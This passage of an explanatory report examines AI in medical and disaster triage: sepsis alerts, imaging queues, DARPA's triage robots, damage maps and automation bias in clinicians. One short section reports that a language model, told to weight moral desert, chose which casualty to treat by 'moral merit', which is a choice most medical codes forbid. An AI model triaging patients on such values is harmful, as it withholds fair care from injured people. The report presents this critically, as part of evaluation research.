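The paper's figures for triage errors are also inconsistent. Two physicians reviewed 300 records from each group, but the paper reports 57 errors among 6,000 Infermedica patients and 162 among 6,000 Manchester patients. In the records the physicians read, the stated rates of 0.93% and 2.70% would be about 3 and 8 errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rate of 0.93% isn't possible in a sample of 300, where two errors would be 0.67% and three would be 1%.

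These may be mistakes in the write-up, and Boğa warns that the study can't establish cause. But Infermedica advertises "61% lower odds of mortality" and says its product "improves clinical outcomes", without that warning. Infermedica also points out in the advertisement that it did not sponsor the study, which rules out one source of bias but doesn't resolve any of the problems above.

### Warning that a patient may have sepsis

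Software that monitors patients after triage has a much longer public record. Epic Systems, which had 42% of the US acute care market in 2024 according to TechTarget, released a sepsis model in 2018. The model updates each patient's score every 15 minutes from their electronic record and alerts staff if the score passes a threshold.

Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by 2021, when University of Michigan researchers published an independent test covering 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%, even though it raised alerts in 6,971 stays. Only about 12% of those alerted stays involved sepsis. The model was also meant to catch patients whom staff had overlooked, but it flagged only 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

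Later work suggested that the model's scores partly reflected what doctors already suspected. Doctors who suspect sepsis order a blood culture and antibiotics, and these orders go into the record that the model uses. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 patients that checked the model's scores at different points in their care. HealthITAnalytics reports that before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the model's accuracy was about 53%, on a measure where guessing would score 50%.

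The same weakness appeared in two Houston emergency departments in 2023. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found that the model gave an alert in the six hours before sepsis in only 14.7% of cases. Half of the alerts for septic patients came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

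Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested tuned versions on 227,091 visits at four health systems, setting the threshold at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

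| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before staff acted | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Septic patients left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and it often gave a warning before staff had ordered any tests or treatment for sepsis. But a hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of cases at Emory, while Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share.

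The last row is also important because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour after arrival until a blood count is available. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, this left 69.9% of cases, and catching 60% of those means catching only about 42% of all cases.

The ratio of false to true alerts depends on how they are counted. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran an untuned copy of the second version at three hospitals near Boston without showing staff the results. It caught 62% of sepsis cases. The researchers found about 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospital stay once, but 24 when they assessed the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

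Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to reduce this burden, but muting can hide an important one. Suppose the woman with the cough sets off an alert at noon, when she does not yet have sepsis. A nurse checks her and finds nothing alarming, and the system mutes further alerts for eight hours. At 5 p.m. she starts to get worse and her score rises again, but no alert appears. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model became barely better than chance at identifying patients about to develop sepsis. It might be safer to let a sharp rise in the score override the mute, but they did not test this.

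Like the Kaiser study of nurses, these tests probably undercount the worst errors, because they leave out cases that nobody recognised. Wong and colleagues, for example, counted a patient as septic only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. They also didn't examine whether the alerts saved lives.

### Moving a scan up the queue

When imaging software misses a stroke or a bleed, the error usually delays the diagnosis rather than preventing it, because a radiologist still reads every scan. The length of the delay depends on the queue of scans waiting to be read.

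In a hypothetical queue, eight scans are waiting, each takes five minutes to read, and the fifth in line shows a bleed.

| | Wait before the scan is read |
|---|---|
| No software | 20 minutes |
| Software flags the bleed | 0 minutes |
| Software misses the bleed and moves three later scans ahead | 35 minutes |

A correct flag saves 20 minutes and a miss adds 15, so for bleeds in this position, the software saves time on average if it finds more than 43% of them (15 divided by 35). Good products should exceed that easily, but patients whose bleeds are hard for the software to detect wait longer, and some of these bleeds may be just as dangerous. An emergency doctor who suspects a bleed can still ring the radiologist, which protects patients with obvious symptoms more than those without.

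Such alerts sped up treatment in a randomized trial that Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues published in JAMA Neurology in 2023. Four stroke centres in the Houston area switched on software that detects blocked brain arteries, at randomly assigned times. Among 243 patients, the time from arrival to the start of the clot-removal procedure fell by about 11 minutes.

In a much larger trial of the same idea, Lin and colleagues randomized 43,234 patients to AI-assisted analysis of their heart tracings (ECGs) or standard care. According to 2 Minute Medicine, the AI significantly shortened the time it took to open a blocked artery in patients having a heart attack. An ECG takes much less time to read than a scan, so the AI probably saved time by alerting the right people sooner.

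Treatment times leave out patients whose blocked arteries both the software and the radiologist missed, because those patients never have the procedure. The trials also focused on the conditions the software was designed to detect, so they don't show whether patients with other urgent conditions waited longer, as they did in the FDA's simulation.

### Who notices an error, and how soon

The three kinds of system differ most in what happens after they underrate someone.

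| System | Who can notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| Acuity recommendation | The triage nurse | Immediately, if she has doubts |
| | The treating clinician | When the patient's turn comes, possibly hours later |
| Sepsis alert | The ward nurse | At the next set of observations, or sooner if the patient looks worse |
| Imaging queue | The radiologist | When the scan reaches the front |

Errors in the imaging queue have the most dependable check, because a radiologist will read the scan however the software rated it. The length of the queue limits the delay a wrong rating can cause, and the hospital can measure that delay exactly. Radiologists also miss findings, particularly if they have come to assume that an unflagged scan is probably normal.

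No expert is scheduled to review a sepsis case that the model misses. The model will calculate a new score 15 minutes later, but that score may be wrong for the same reason. The patient's best protection is routine observations. Under the National Early Warning Score rules described earlier, staff would take observations for the woman with the cough at least every hour, whether or not any AI had raised an alert.

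An acuity recommendation gets the fastest check, because the nurse is looking at the patient when it appears. But if the nurse accepts a level that understates the urgency, the error can also take the longest to correct, because the patient returns to the waiting room and may have no further observations for hours. A patient wrongly put at level 4 might see a clinician sooner than one wrongly put at level 3, because the fast-track area moves quickly, but the clinician there will be expecting a minor problem.

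### Checking the nurse's decision

AI could also help catch patients in the waiting room whose priority was set too low. *Beyond Vital Signs* (2026) presents a model that runs after a nurse assigns a low priority and picks out patients who need a second look. The study used the records of 10,792 adults at two South Korean hospitals whom nurses had first put at level 4 or 5 on the country's five-level scale. Staff later moved 941 of them, or 8.7%, to a more urgent level.

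The model uses 43 pieces of information from triage, including pain, time since symptoms began, how the patient arrived and vital signs. It ranked patients much better than the National Early Warning Score, which is based on vital signs. This is unsurprising, since nurses had given these patients a low priority partly because their vital signs looked normal. The table applies the study's results to 1,000 low-priority patients, 87 of whom staff would later upgrade.

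| Review everyone with a risk above | Patients to review | Later upgrades caught | Later upgrades missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 254 | 50 | 37 |
| 5% | 533 | 69 | 18 |
| 3% | 855 | 82 | 5 |

The researchers prefer the 5% threshold, but a busy department would struggle to review more than half of its low-priority patients. The 10% threshold looks more practical. Lowering it to 5% would mean 279 more reviews to find 19 more patients, or about 15 reviews for each. Most upgrades were also modest, with 94% of the patients moving only to level 3.

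Under the Korean rules, staff can raise a patient's triage level during a visit but can't lower it. The model therefore can't undo a correct high priority, unlike software that proposes a level before the nurse decides.

Its main limitation is that it learned from errors that staff had eventually noticed, so it may be poor at finding the kinds of emergency that nobody recognised. Some of the upgraded patients may also have got worse after a correct first decision. Recording oxygen levels more often is a simpler measure that might also help. Nurses had not recorded one for 80% of these patients, and the researchers filled the gap by assuming a healthy 98%.

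The study used past records, and no department has yet relied on the model. Since staff upgraded all 941 patients without its help, its value depends on how much sooner it would have prompted them. A hospital could test this by running the model without showing staff its flags and measuring the time between each flag and the upgrade that followed. The extra reviews might be justified if that gap were two hours, but hardly if it were ten minutes.

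## Sorting casualties and damage after a disaster

Hospital staff eventually see almost everyone in the waiting room, so a triage error there mostly causes a delay. After an earthquake or a bombing, rescuers may have more casualties than they can treat and may not know where they all are. AI can assess casualties using drones and robots, and rank damaged buildings using aerial images. Most of the evidence on AI casualty assessment comes from exercises, but responders have used AI damage maps after real disasters.

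### START by hand

Many American fire and ambulance services sort casualties with START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), which takes under a minute per person. The responder follows a series of steps and stops at the first one that determines the person's category.

1. Walking. Anyone who can walk is minor (green).
2. Breathing. If a casualty isn't breathing, the responder opens the airway. If breathing still doesn't start, the casualty is dead or beyond help (black). If it starts, or if the casualty is taking more than 30 breaths a minute, the category is immediate (red).
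3. Circulation. A casualty with no pulse at the wrist is red.
4. Commands. A casualty who can't follow a simple instruction, such as "squeeze my hand", is red. Everyone else is delayed (yellow).

Suppose a tornado hits a market and a responder reaches two people. A man with a broken thigh can't walk, but he is taking 24 breaths a minute, has a pulse at the wrist and squeezes the responder's hand, so the responder tags him yellow. A woman beside him isn't breathing, even after the responder opens her airway, so the responder tags her black. If the man keeps bleeding inside his leg and his breathing rises to 34 breaths a minute, he should be retagged red at the second step, but this will happen only if somebody checks him again.

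The woman would come first on an ordinary day, and the Copenhagen software was meant to find people like her faster. At the market she comes last because the responder could probably save more lives by treating others. To use invented figures, resuscitation might take 20 minutes and give her a 3% chance of living. In the same 20 minutes, the responder could stop the bleeding of four other people and raise each one's chance of survival by 30 percentage points. The responder would then save an average of 0.03 lives by staying with the woman and 1.2 by moving on.

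If ten more crews arrive, somebody should try to resuscitate a patient who was passed over when help was scarce. The START triage method is designed for scarcity and has no step for this, so responders have to notice for themselves when enough help has arrived. In one task of DARPA's *Data Competition*, which uses hospital trauma records instead of robots, algorithms must adjust their recommendations to the medical resources available.

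### Assessing casualties from a distance

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the Triage Challenge from 2024 to 2026 to test how much machines could help with this work. DARPA (2026) wants drones and ground robots to identify the casualties who most urgently need a medic's hands-on assessment. The machines would therefore rank people no medic has seen, which is when human oversight is weakest.

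All three events were exercises. The scores come from DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*. The scoring changed each year, so the totals can't show whether the machines improved.

| Event | Test conditions | Leading teams |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, Georgia | Three courses representing military and civilian disasters | DART 92.5, Coordinated Robotics 84.0, RoboScout 73.0 |
| 2025, Georgia | Plane crash and night ambush, with smoke, darkness and hidden casualties | DART 728, RoboScout 630, Coordinated Robotics 546 |
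| 2026, Texas | Component tests, then medics and machines working together | RoboScout first, DART second |

The machines were unreliable at first. In 2024, 13 of the 33 runs scored zero, and six of the 11 teams had at least two such runs. In 2025, results varied with the scene. DART led the plane crash course with 536 points but came fourth in the night ambush with 192, while UAS-DTU scored 109 in the plane crash and 278 in the ambush. The courses may not have offered the same number of points, but the change in ranking suggests that success in one kind of disaster poorly predicts success in another.

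A robot has to replace each step of START with something it can measure without touching anyone. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes how a University of Pennsylvania team tried to do this. A drone finds people, and ground robots then drive up to them. The ground robots use a loudspeaker to give instructions, a microphone to record the reply, and cameras to look for wounds.

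Breathing rate was hard to measure. In 2024 the team used a radar that detected chest movement, but it needed a view of the front of the chest. When the radar gave no result, the system reported an estimate from a video model, which the team knew tended to give an average breathing rate. Under START, a casualty who takes more than 30 breaths a minute is tagged red, so a woman taking 36 could get a normal reading and drop to yellow. The model also tended to report a heart rate of 72 to 78 beats a minute, whatever the true value. For 2025 the team switched to a heat camera that tracked breath at the nostrils, with another radar as backup.

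Severe bleeding was even harder to identify. On the team's own test images, its three methods were right 43.9% to 50.5% of the time, although the question had only two possible answers. The best methods for wounds were right 64% to 84% of the time, depending on the part of the body. A photograph shows a wound but may not show how fast it is bleeding.

The system could also miss a person by merging their record with someone else's. It treated any detection within two metres of a known casualty as the same casualty, which kept one person from appearing on the map several times. But people often lie close together after an explosion, and the 2025 course included casualties with overlapping limbs.

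### Filling in what the sensors missed

Team Chiron, which finished fourth in 2024, inferred missing readings. Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage*, explain that the team had too little data to train a model to do this, so it asked three emergency specialists which injuries tend to occur together. The team turned their answers into a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that change as evidence arrives.

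For example, suppose one casualty in ten has lost a leg, and that severe bleeding affects 90% of those people and 15% of everyone else. Before the robot looks, the chance of severe bleeding is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 22.5%. If a camera detects a missing leg, the chance rises to 90%, even though no sensor has measured any bleeding. (The 90% is in the range the specialists gave for such strong links, and the other numbers are invented.)

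The team tested this on 20 casualties, played by volunteers and manikins, with nine findings to report for each.

| | Sensors alone | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported, out of 180 | 55 | 171 |
| Findings correct | 25 | 96 |
| Share of reported findings that were correct | 45% | 56% |

The network nearly quadrupled the number of correct findings, mainly by adding findings where the sensors had produced none. The sensors alone produced no findings on head wounds, torso wounds or movement for any casualty. The network assessed all three for 19 casualties, and 34 of those 57 findings were correct. Some may have been easy to get right, since "normal" would usually be correct for the head if few people in the exercise had head wounds.

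In *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026), the system assessed severe bleeding correctly for 12 of the 19 casualties the robots found. Tossing a coin would do at least that well about 18% of the time, so the test can't show that the system detects bleeding at all. The robots never found the twentieth casualty, and the analysis leaves out a third run that was spoiled by a hardware failure.

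Inferred answers are useful to a medic who knows they are inferred. If the screen shows "no head wound" the same way whether or not a camera saw the head, she has no reason to check it herself.

The competition's scoring gave teams little reason to leave an answer blank. In 2024 a wrong answer carried no penalty. Under the 2025 rules in DARPA's *Systems Competition*, a correct answer about severe bleeding earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 2. If the chance of being right is p and a blank scores 0, answering earns an average of 4p − 2(1 − p), or 6p − 2, points. This is positive whenever p is above one-third, so even a coin toss would gain a point on average. The penalty was the same whether the robot missed real bleeding or reported bleeding that wasn't there, although the first mistake is far more likely to kill. A system for real disasters should be able to report "unknown" and pass the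 casualty to a medic.

### The 2026 finals

The DARPA Triage Challenge finals took place in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. The final scenario was a tornado at an open-air market with 54 casualties, according to Violante (2026) in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*. Some casualties lay in collapsed buildings and basements, some were slumped in cars, and others walked around asking for help. RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won the $1.5 million grand prize with custom drones and three four-legged Spot robots.

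The deciding stage of DARPA's *Systems Competition* scored medics and machines together. Half the marks were for how quickly and accurately the machines located and sorted casualties, 30% for choosing whom to evacuate, and 20% for the share of severely injured people whom medics treated before their simulated deaths. Teams received 15 bonus points if the machines worked autonomously for at least 60% of the run. The bonus rewards machines that leave medics free to treat people, but it could also discourage a team from stepping in to correct a machine.

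DART won the separate prizes for finding casualties, rapid triage and assessing wounds, but RoboScout won DARPA's grand prize for saving the most lives with medics. As in Copenhagen, the better detector did not necessarily produce the better result once people had to act on what it found. DARPA's list of winners gives no scores for the finals, so the gap may have been small. It also gives no results for medics working without robots, which would be needed to show whether the robots help.

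### When experts disagree about who goes first

Some triage decisions would depend on judgement even with perfect sensors. When two casualties are both red and there is only one medic, experienced medics may disagree about whom to treat first. In 2022, DARPA started a programme called In the Moment to study whether people would delegate such decisions to an algorithm. Its approach is to measure the values behind a trusted person's choices, build an algorithm that weighs them similarly, and test whether professionals would let it decide.

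*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) provides a set of triage scenarios whose possible answers reflect different values, and instructions that make a language model favour one of those values. For instance, a model told to have "low protocol focus" may break a rule if following it would lead to a worse outcome. The other values are fairness, risk aversion, continuing care for a current patient, utilitarianism and moral desert (what a person deserves).

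In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a model has to decide whether to treat a thief or the man who tried to stop him first. When the researchers set the model to give high weight to moral desert, it switched to treating the man who intervened first, citing his greater "moral merit". Most medical codes forbid doctors to choose patients this way.

This shows that a sentence of instructions can change who gets treated, but it doesn't show that the model makes good decisions. If experts disagree about the right answer, a reviewer can't count wrong choices, but can count it as an error when the model departs from the values it was given or treats similar casualties differently. Somebody with public authority has to choose those values beforehand, just as they have to decide how heavily to weigh a missed emergency, and the record of each decision should include the values used.

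### Ranking damaged buildings

Rescuers also have to decide which streets to search first. A damage-mapping model usually works in four steps.

1. It takes an image from before the disaster and finds the outline of each building.
2. It lines up a new image with the old one.
3. It compares the two images of each building and assigns a level, often no damage, minor damage, major damage or destroyed.
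4. It adds up the results by street or district, so that responders can rank them.

Unlike the DARPA systems, these models have worked in real emergencies. After the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye, rescue teams in Adıyaman used xView2, a set of models from a Pentagon-backed competition. Ritwik Gupta, one of its creators, told *MIT Technology Review* that it had helped teams find damage they didn't know about. That is a benefit, but we can't tell from his account how much damage the software missed.

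After a tornado hit Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in 2023, Microsoft researchers working with the American Red Cross labelled some buildings in new satellite images and trained a model on them. *Rapid building damage assessment workflow* (Robinson et al., 2023) compared the model's output with damage data later collected in the field. The model found 80% of the damaged buildings, and 86% of the buildings it flagged were damaged. For every 100 damaged buildings, it would therefore miss 20 and wrongly flag about 13 undamaged ones. The work took under two hours per satellite scene.

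In 2024, a team including Robin Murphy, a specialist in disaster robotics at Texas A&M University, used a model on drone images after Hurricanes Debby and Helene. The model assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, according to *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025). This figure doesn't measure whether the labels were correct.

The labels used to train and test these models are also open to question. In *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (2025), Manzini, Perali and colleagues, again including Murphy, compared the damage labels people gave to 15,814 buildings from satellite and drone images after Hurricanes Harvey, Michael and Ian. The labels differed for 29% of the buildings, and the satellite labels under-reported damage by at least 20% relative to the drone labels. The drone labels are probably more accurate because drone images show more detail,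 but nobody can be sure without ground inspections. A model that perfectly reproduced the satellite labels would score well when tested against them and still rank many damaged houses too low.

### Why errors stay hidden

In the first days after a disaster, few people have time to check a damage map for errors. After the Los Angeles fires in January 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory mapped probable damage by comparing satellite radar images taken before and after. State inspectors also examined buildings one by one and recorded more than 16,000 as destroyed. Such a survey can reveal mistakes in the map, but it is finished only after the search for survivors has ended.

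Each disaster also differs from those in the training data. A burned house leaves an obvious patch of ash, but an earthquake can crush a building's lower floors while its roof still looks nearly intact from above. Casualties can look unfamiliar too, and those half-buried in rubble or missing a limb are often the people who most need finding. In the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage*, a RoboScout engineer says humans are good at recognising such casualties, whereas robots will miss anything unlike their training data.

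Missing data causes a different kind of error, because a place nobody has seen can look safe. In this invented example, cloud hides most of one district and all of another.

| District | Buildings | Visible in new images | Visibly destroyed | Share of visible buildings destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 400 | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Hillside | 400 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Valley | 400 | 0 | 0 | Unknown |

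If the hidden buildings in Hillside are like the visible ones, 240 are destroyed there, twice as many as in Harbour. Rescuers using a map that counts only visible destroyed buildings would still go to Harbour first, and they would go to Valley last only because there is no image of it. This ranking would be wrong even if the model labelled every visible building correctly.

Rankings based on emergency calls or social media posts fail in the same way. If the earthquake has knocked out the phone masts, the worst-hit district may send the fewest messages. A map should therefore show unseen areas as "not assessed" instead of "no damage", and its users need a rule for sending a drone or a crew there.

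### How responders can check

The most direct check is to visit a random sample of buildings. The sample has to include buildings the model rated as undamaged, because rescuers go where the map shows damage, so the errors they find are mostly false alarms. If a team visits 100 buildings rated as undamaged and finds no serious damage, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3%, by the rule of three. Among 5,000 such buildings, that could still mean 150 serious misses. Even this small sample takes people away from rescue work, so a service might ask crews to check a few extra buildings on their way to other jobs.

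A second source of information can help if it fails for different reasons than the first. Radar works through cloud and smoke, a drone can photograph the side of a building, and a neighbour can say who was at home. Running another model on the same satellite image helps much less, because cloud hides the same areas from both models.

Reassessing casualties can reveal changes in their condition as well as triage mistakes. The man with the broken thigh was correctly tagged yellow until his breathing sped up. Under DARPA's 2025 rules, teams earned points for reassessing a casualty only if the first assessment had been right and the casualty's condition had since changed. A robot earned nothing for correcting its own mistake, though in a real disaster that correction could save someone who had been given too low a priority.

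There are few documented cases of someone dying because an AI damage map or casualty report was wrong. The small number probably reflects poor records more than safe systems. The organisers of an exercise know each casualty's location and condition, so they can count the errors. After a real earthquake, a search team that reaches a collapsed building too late may be unable to tell whether it went elsewhere first because of the map. To find out, investigators would need the map as it looked at the time, including the areas not yet assessed, and a log of where each team went and what it found.

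## Making the human check work under time pressure

In dispatch centres and hospitals, a person can usually overrule the AI before its advice affects a patient. This protects patients only if that person recognises the AI's mistakes in the time available. In experiments that gave clinicians deliberately wrong AI advice, they often followed it, even after 20 hours of training in using AI critically.

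### Accepting wrong advice and ignoring right advice

Suppose software puts the 68-year-old woman with the cough at level 4, and a nurse who had suspected sepsis changes her mind. This is automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation. On another night the software correctly warns of sepsis, but the nurse dismisses the warning because the last 20 were false. Telling staff to be more sceptical might prevent the first mistake but cause more of the second, so a service has to measure the two separately.

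False alerts make the second mistake more likely because they make ignoring alerts seem sensible. A nurse who receives 24 sepsis alerts, one of them true, will be right 23 times if she ignores them all. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies that looked at alerts, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Staff ignored alarms and sometimes switched them off. Junior doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they missed some alerts altogether and took in others only superficially.

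More alerts may also mean less attention to each one. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of UK hospitals in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who got fewer than ten. The nurses with the most alerts may also have worked on the busiest wards, so the alerts may not be the only cause.

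A model's sensitivity overstates its value when staff ignore many of its alerts. Suppose a model flags 85% of emergencies, but staff act on only half of its correct alerts. Its alerts then lead to action in 42.5% of emergencies. If a higher threshold cut sensitivity to 75%, but staff acted on 80% of correct alerts because there were fewer false ones, that share would rise to 60%. These figures are invented, but a service can measure how often its own staff respond.

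### Clinicians given wrong advice

The clearest test of automation bias in AI-trained doctors is a randomized trial from Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In summer 2025, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI training course each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

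Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points. If the scores cover all six cases and the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss on the three flawed cases was about 28 points. Under the EU AI Act, overseers are expected to stay alert to automation bias, but this trial suggests that knowing about it gives limited protection. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

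*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an experiment closer to triage, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for the patient. Some saw an AI estimate of the chance of an emergency. When the AI was most accurate, participants' ratings separated emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than without it, but when it was most misleading, they did so 96% to 120% worse.

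On this measure, a fall of 100% means that participants no longer told emergencies apart from other patients, and a larger fall means that they were more worried about the other patients than about the emergencies. They had found many of these cases easy without AI. The follow-up analysis suggests that they couldn't reliably tell when the software was wrong, not that they had knowingly handed it the decision.

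Experience seems to help clinicians resist wrong AI suggestions, though not always. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, automation bias was strongest in medical students and absent in clinicians with at least 11 years' experience. But in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a study of only ten clinicians, the more experienced ones followed the AI more.

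People can also be good at resisting wrong advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* reports a 2026 trial in which the AI showed pathologists a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Only 12 readings, one for every ten wrong predictions, met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The pathologists could check the prediction against the tissue in front of them, whereas a dispatcher has only a caller's description.

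### Less time to decide

Few experiments have varied the time available. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI. For half the images, a ten-second countdown ran on screen. Wrong AI estimates turned correct answers into wrong ones in 19 of 280 assisted estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it.

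The countdown made staff move their estimates further towards the AI's. When bad advice misled them, their answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. With only 38 such cases, this comparison is rough. Some staff might also have changed their answers on a second viewing even without the AI.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found a similar pattern in 129 members of the public. Participants saw two faces for two, five or ten seconds, decided whether the faces showed the same person, then saw the answer from an automated system that was right 92.3% of the time. They changed their decision in 17.7% of two-second trials and 14.8% of ten-second trials. When the system was wrong, its answer cut their accuracy by 44% in the two-second trials and 31% in the ten-second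 trials, but this difference was not statistically significant. The system made only two errors in each condition, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

When the system was wrong, participants switched to its answer in 33% of the trials where they had been guessing, but in only 6.7% of those where they had been sure. Someone with ten seconds to judge a call will guess more often. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure made people worse at both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The experiments suggest that people rely more on AI when rushed, but they don't show how many more errors get through, and none of them took place in a dispatch centre.

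### The misses that remain

The share of emergencies that the AI and the person both miss is the AI's miss rate multiplied by the share of its misses that the person fails to catch. If the AI misses 10% of emergencies and the person fails to catch 40% of those, 4% of all emergencies go uncaught.

Using the person's general miss rate for the second number can give a badly wrong result, as the 2014 Copenhagen recordings show. The counts below come from the results given earlier for the cardiac arrest model and the dispatchers, who were working without it.

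| | Dispatcher recognised | Dispatcher missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recognised | 655 | 117 | 772 |
| Model missed | 10 | 136 | 146 |
| **Total** | 665 | 253 | 918 |

1. The model missed 146 of 918 arrests, or 15.9%.
2. The dispatchers missed 253 of 918, or 27.6%.
3. If the two kinds of miss were unrelated, both would miss 15.9% × 27.6% = 4.4% of arrests, or about 40.
4. In fact the dispatchers missed 136 of the model's 146 misses, or 93.2%, so both missed 15.9% × 93.2% = 14.8%.

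The dispatchers recognised 72% of arrests overall but only 7% of those the model missed, so they would have added very little as a safeguard against its misses. Both the dispatchers and the model depended on what the caller could tell them. The model recognised 46% of the arrests the dispatchers missed, so it was a much better safeguard against their misses.

Errors don't always overlap like this. In the intensive-care experiment, the algorithm performed poorly on cases that nurses found easy, so the nurses could have caught many of its errors if they had trusted their own judgement. Automation bias reduces this benefit. Suppose nurses working alone would recognise 60 of every 100 emergencies that an AI misses, but abandon their correct judgement in a third of those 60 cases after seeing its advice. They would then catch only 40. If the AI misses 10% of all emergencies, 6% would still be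 missed after the nurses' check, instead of 4%.

A person can also add errors by overruling correct advice. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) includes a simulation that counts both these errors and those from following wrong advice. In a simpler version that counts only the latter, an AI must be at least 89% accurate to keep errors below 10% when novices use it for complex tasks. This estimate is only illustrative, because the data on how readily people follow AI came from members of the public predicting the results of speed dates.

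A service can measure the overlap before it starts using an AI. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose having clinicians and the model judge the same cases separately, then counting how often both are wrong. They suggest rejecting a model if this happens more than 1.2 times as often as expected by chance. Proving that a model meets this limit takes a lot of data. At the error rates in their example, a pair with unrelated errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A smaller service could still count how many of the AI's known misses its staff recognise, and would at least detect an overlap as large as Copenhagen's.

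### Recording the person's judgement first

One remedy is to hide the AI's advice until the nurse or dispatcher has entered a priority, which should reduce anchoring. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians rarely switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, but were more open to wrong suggestions that appeared early.

People who judge first can still abandon a correct answer after seeing the AI's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease before seeing an AI's answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw it. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, the physician abandoned the right answer.

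*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial in which 70 clinicians either saw the AI's opinion first or gave their own first. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and took 631 seconds per case, while those who judged first scored 82% and took 688 seconds. Neither difference was significant. The AI's advice was mostly good and the researchers planted no errors, so the trial provides little evidence about which order catches more mistakes.

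The main benefit of having the nurse answer first may be the record it creates. If the nurse enters level 2 and the AI then recommends level 4, the department can keep the patient at level 2 until someone resolves the disagreement. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending such cases to a second clinician who has seen neither answer. The service should also hide the nurse's answer from the AI. In an analysis of 58 cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI gave all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% of the time when it answered first.

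### Giving a reason with the alert

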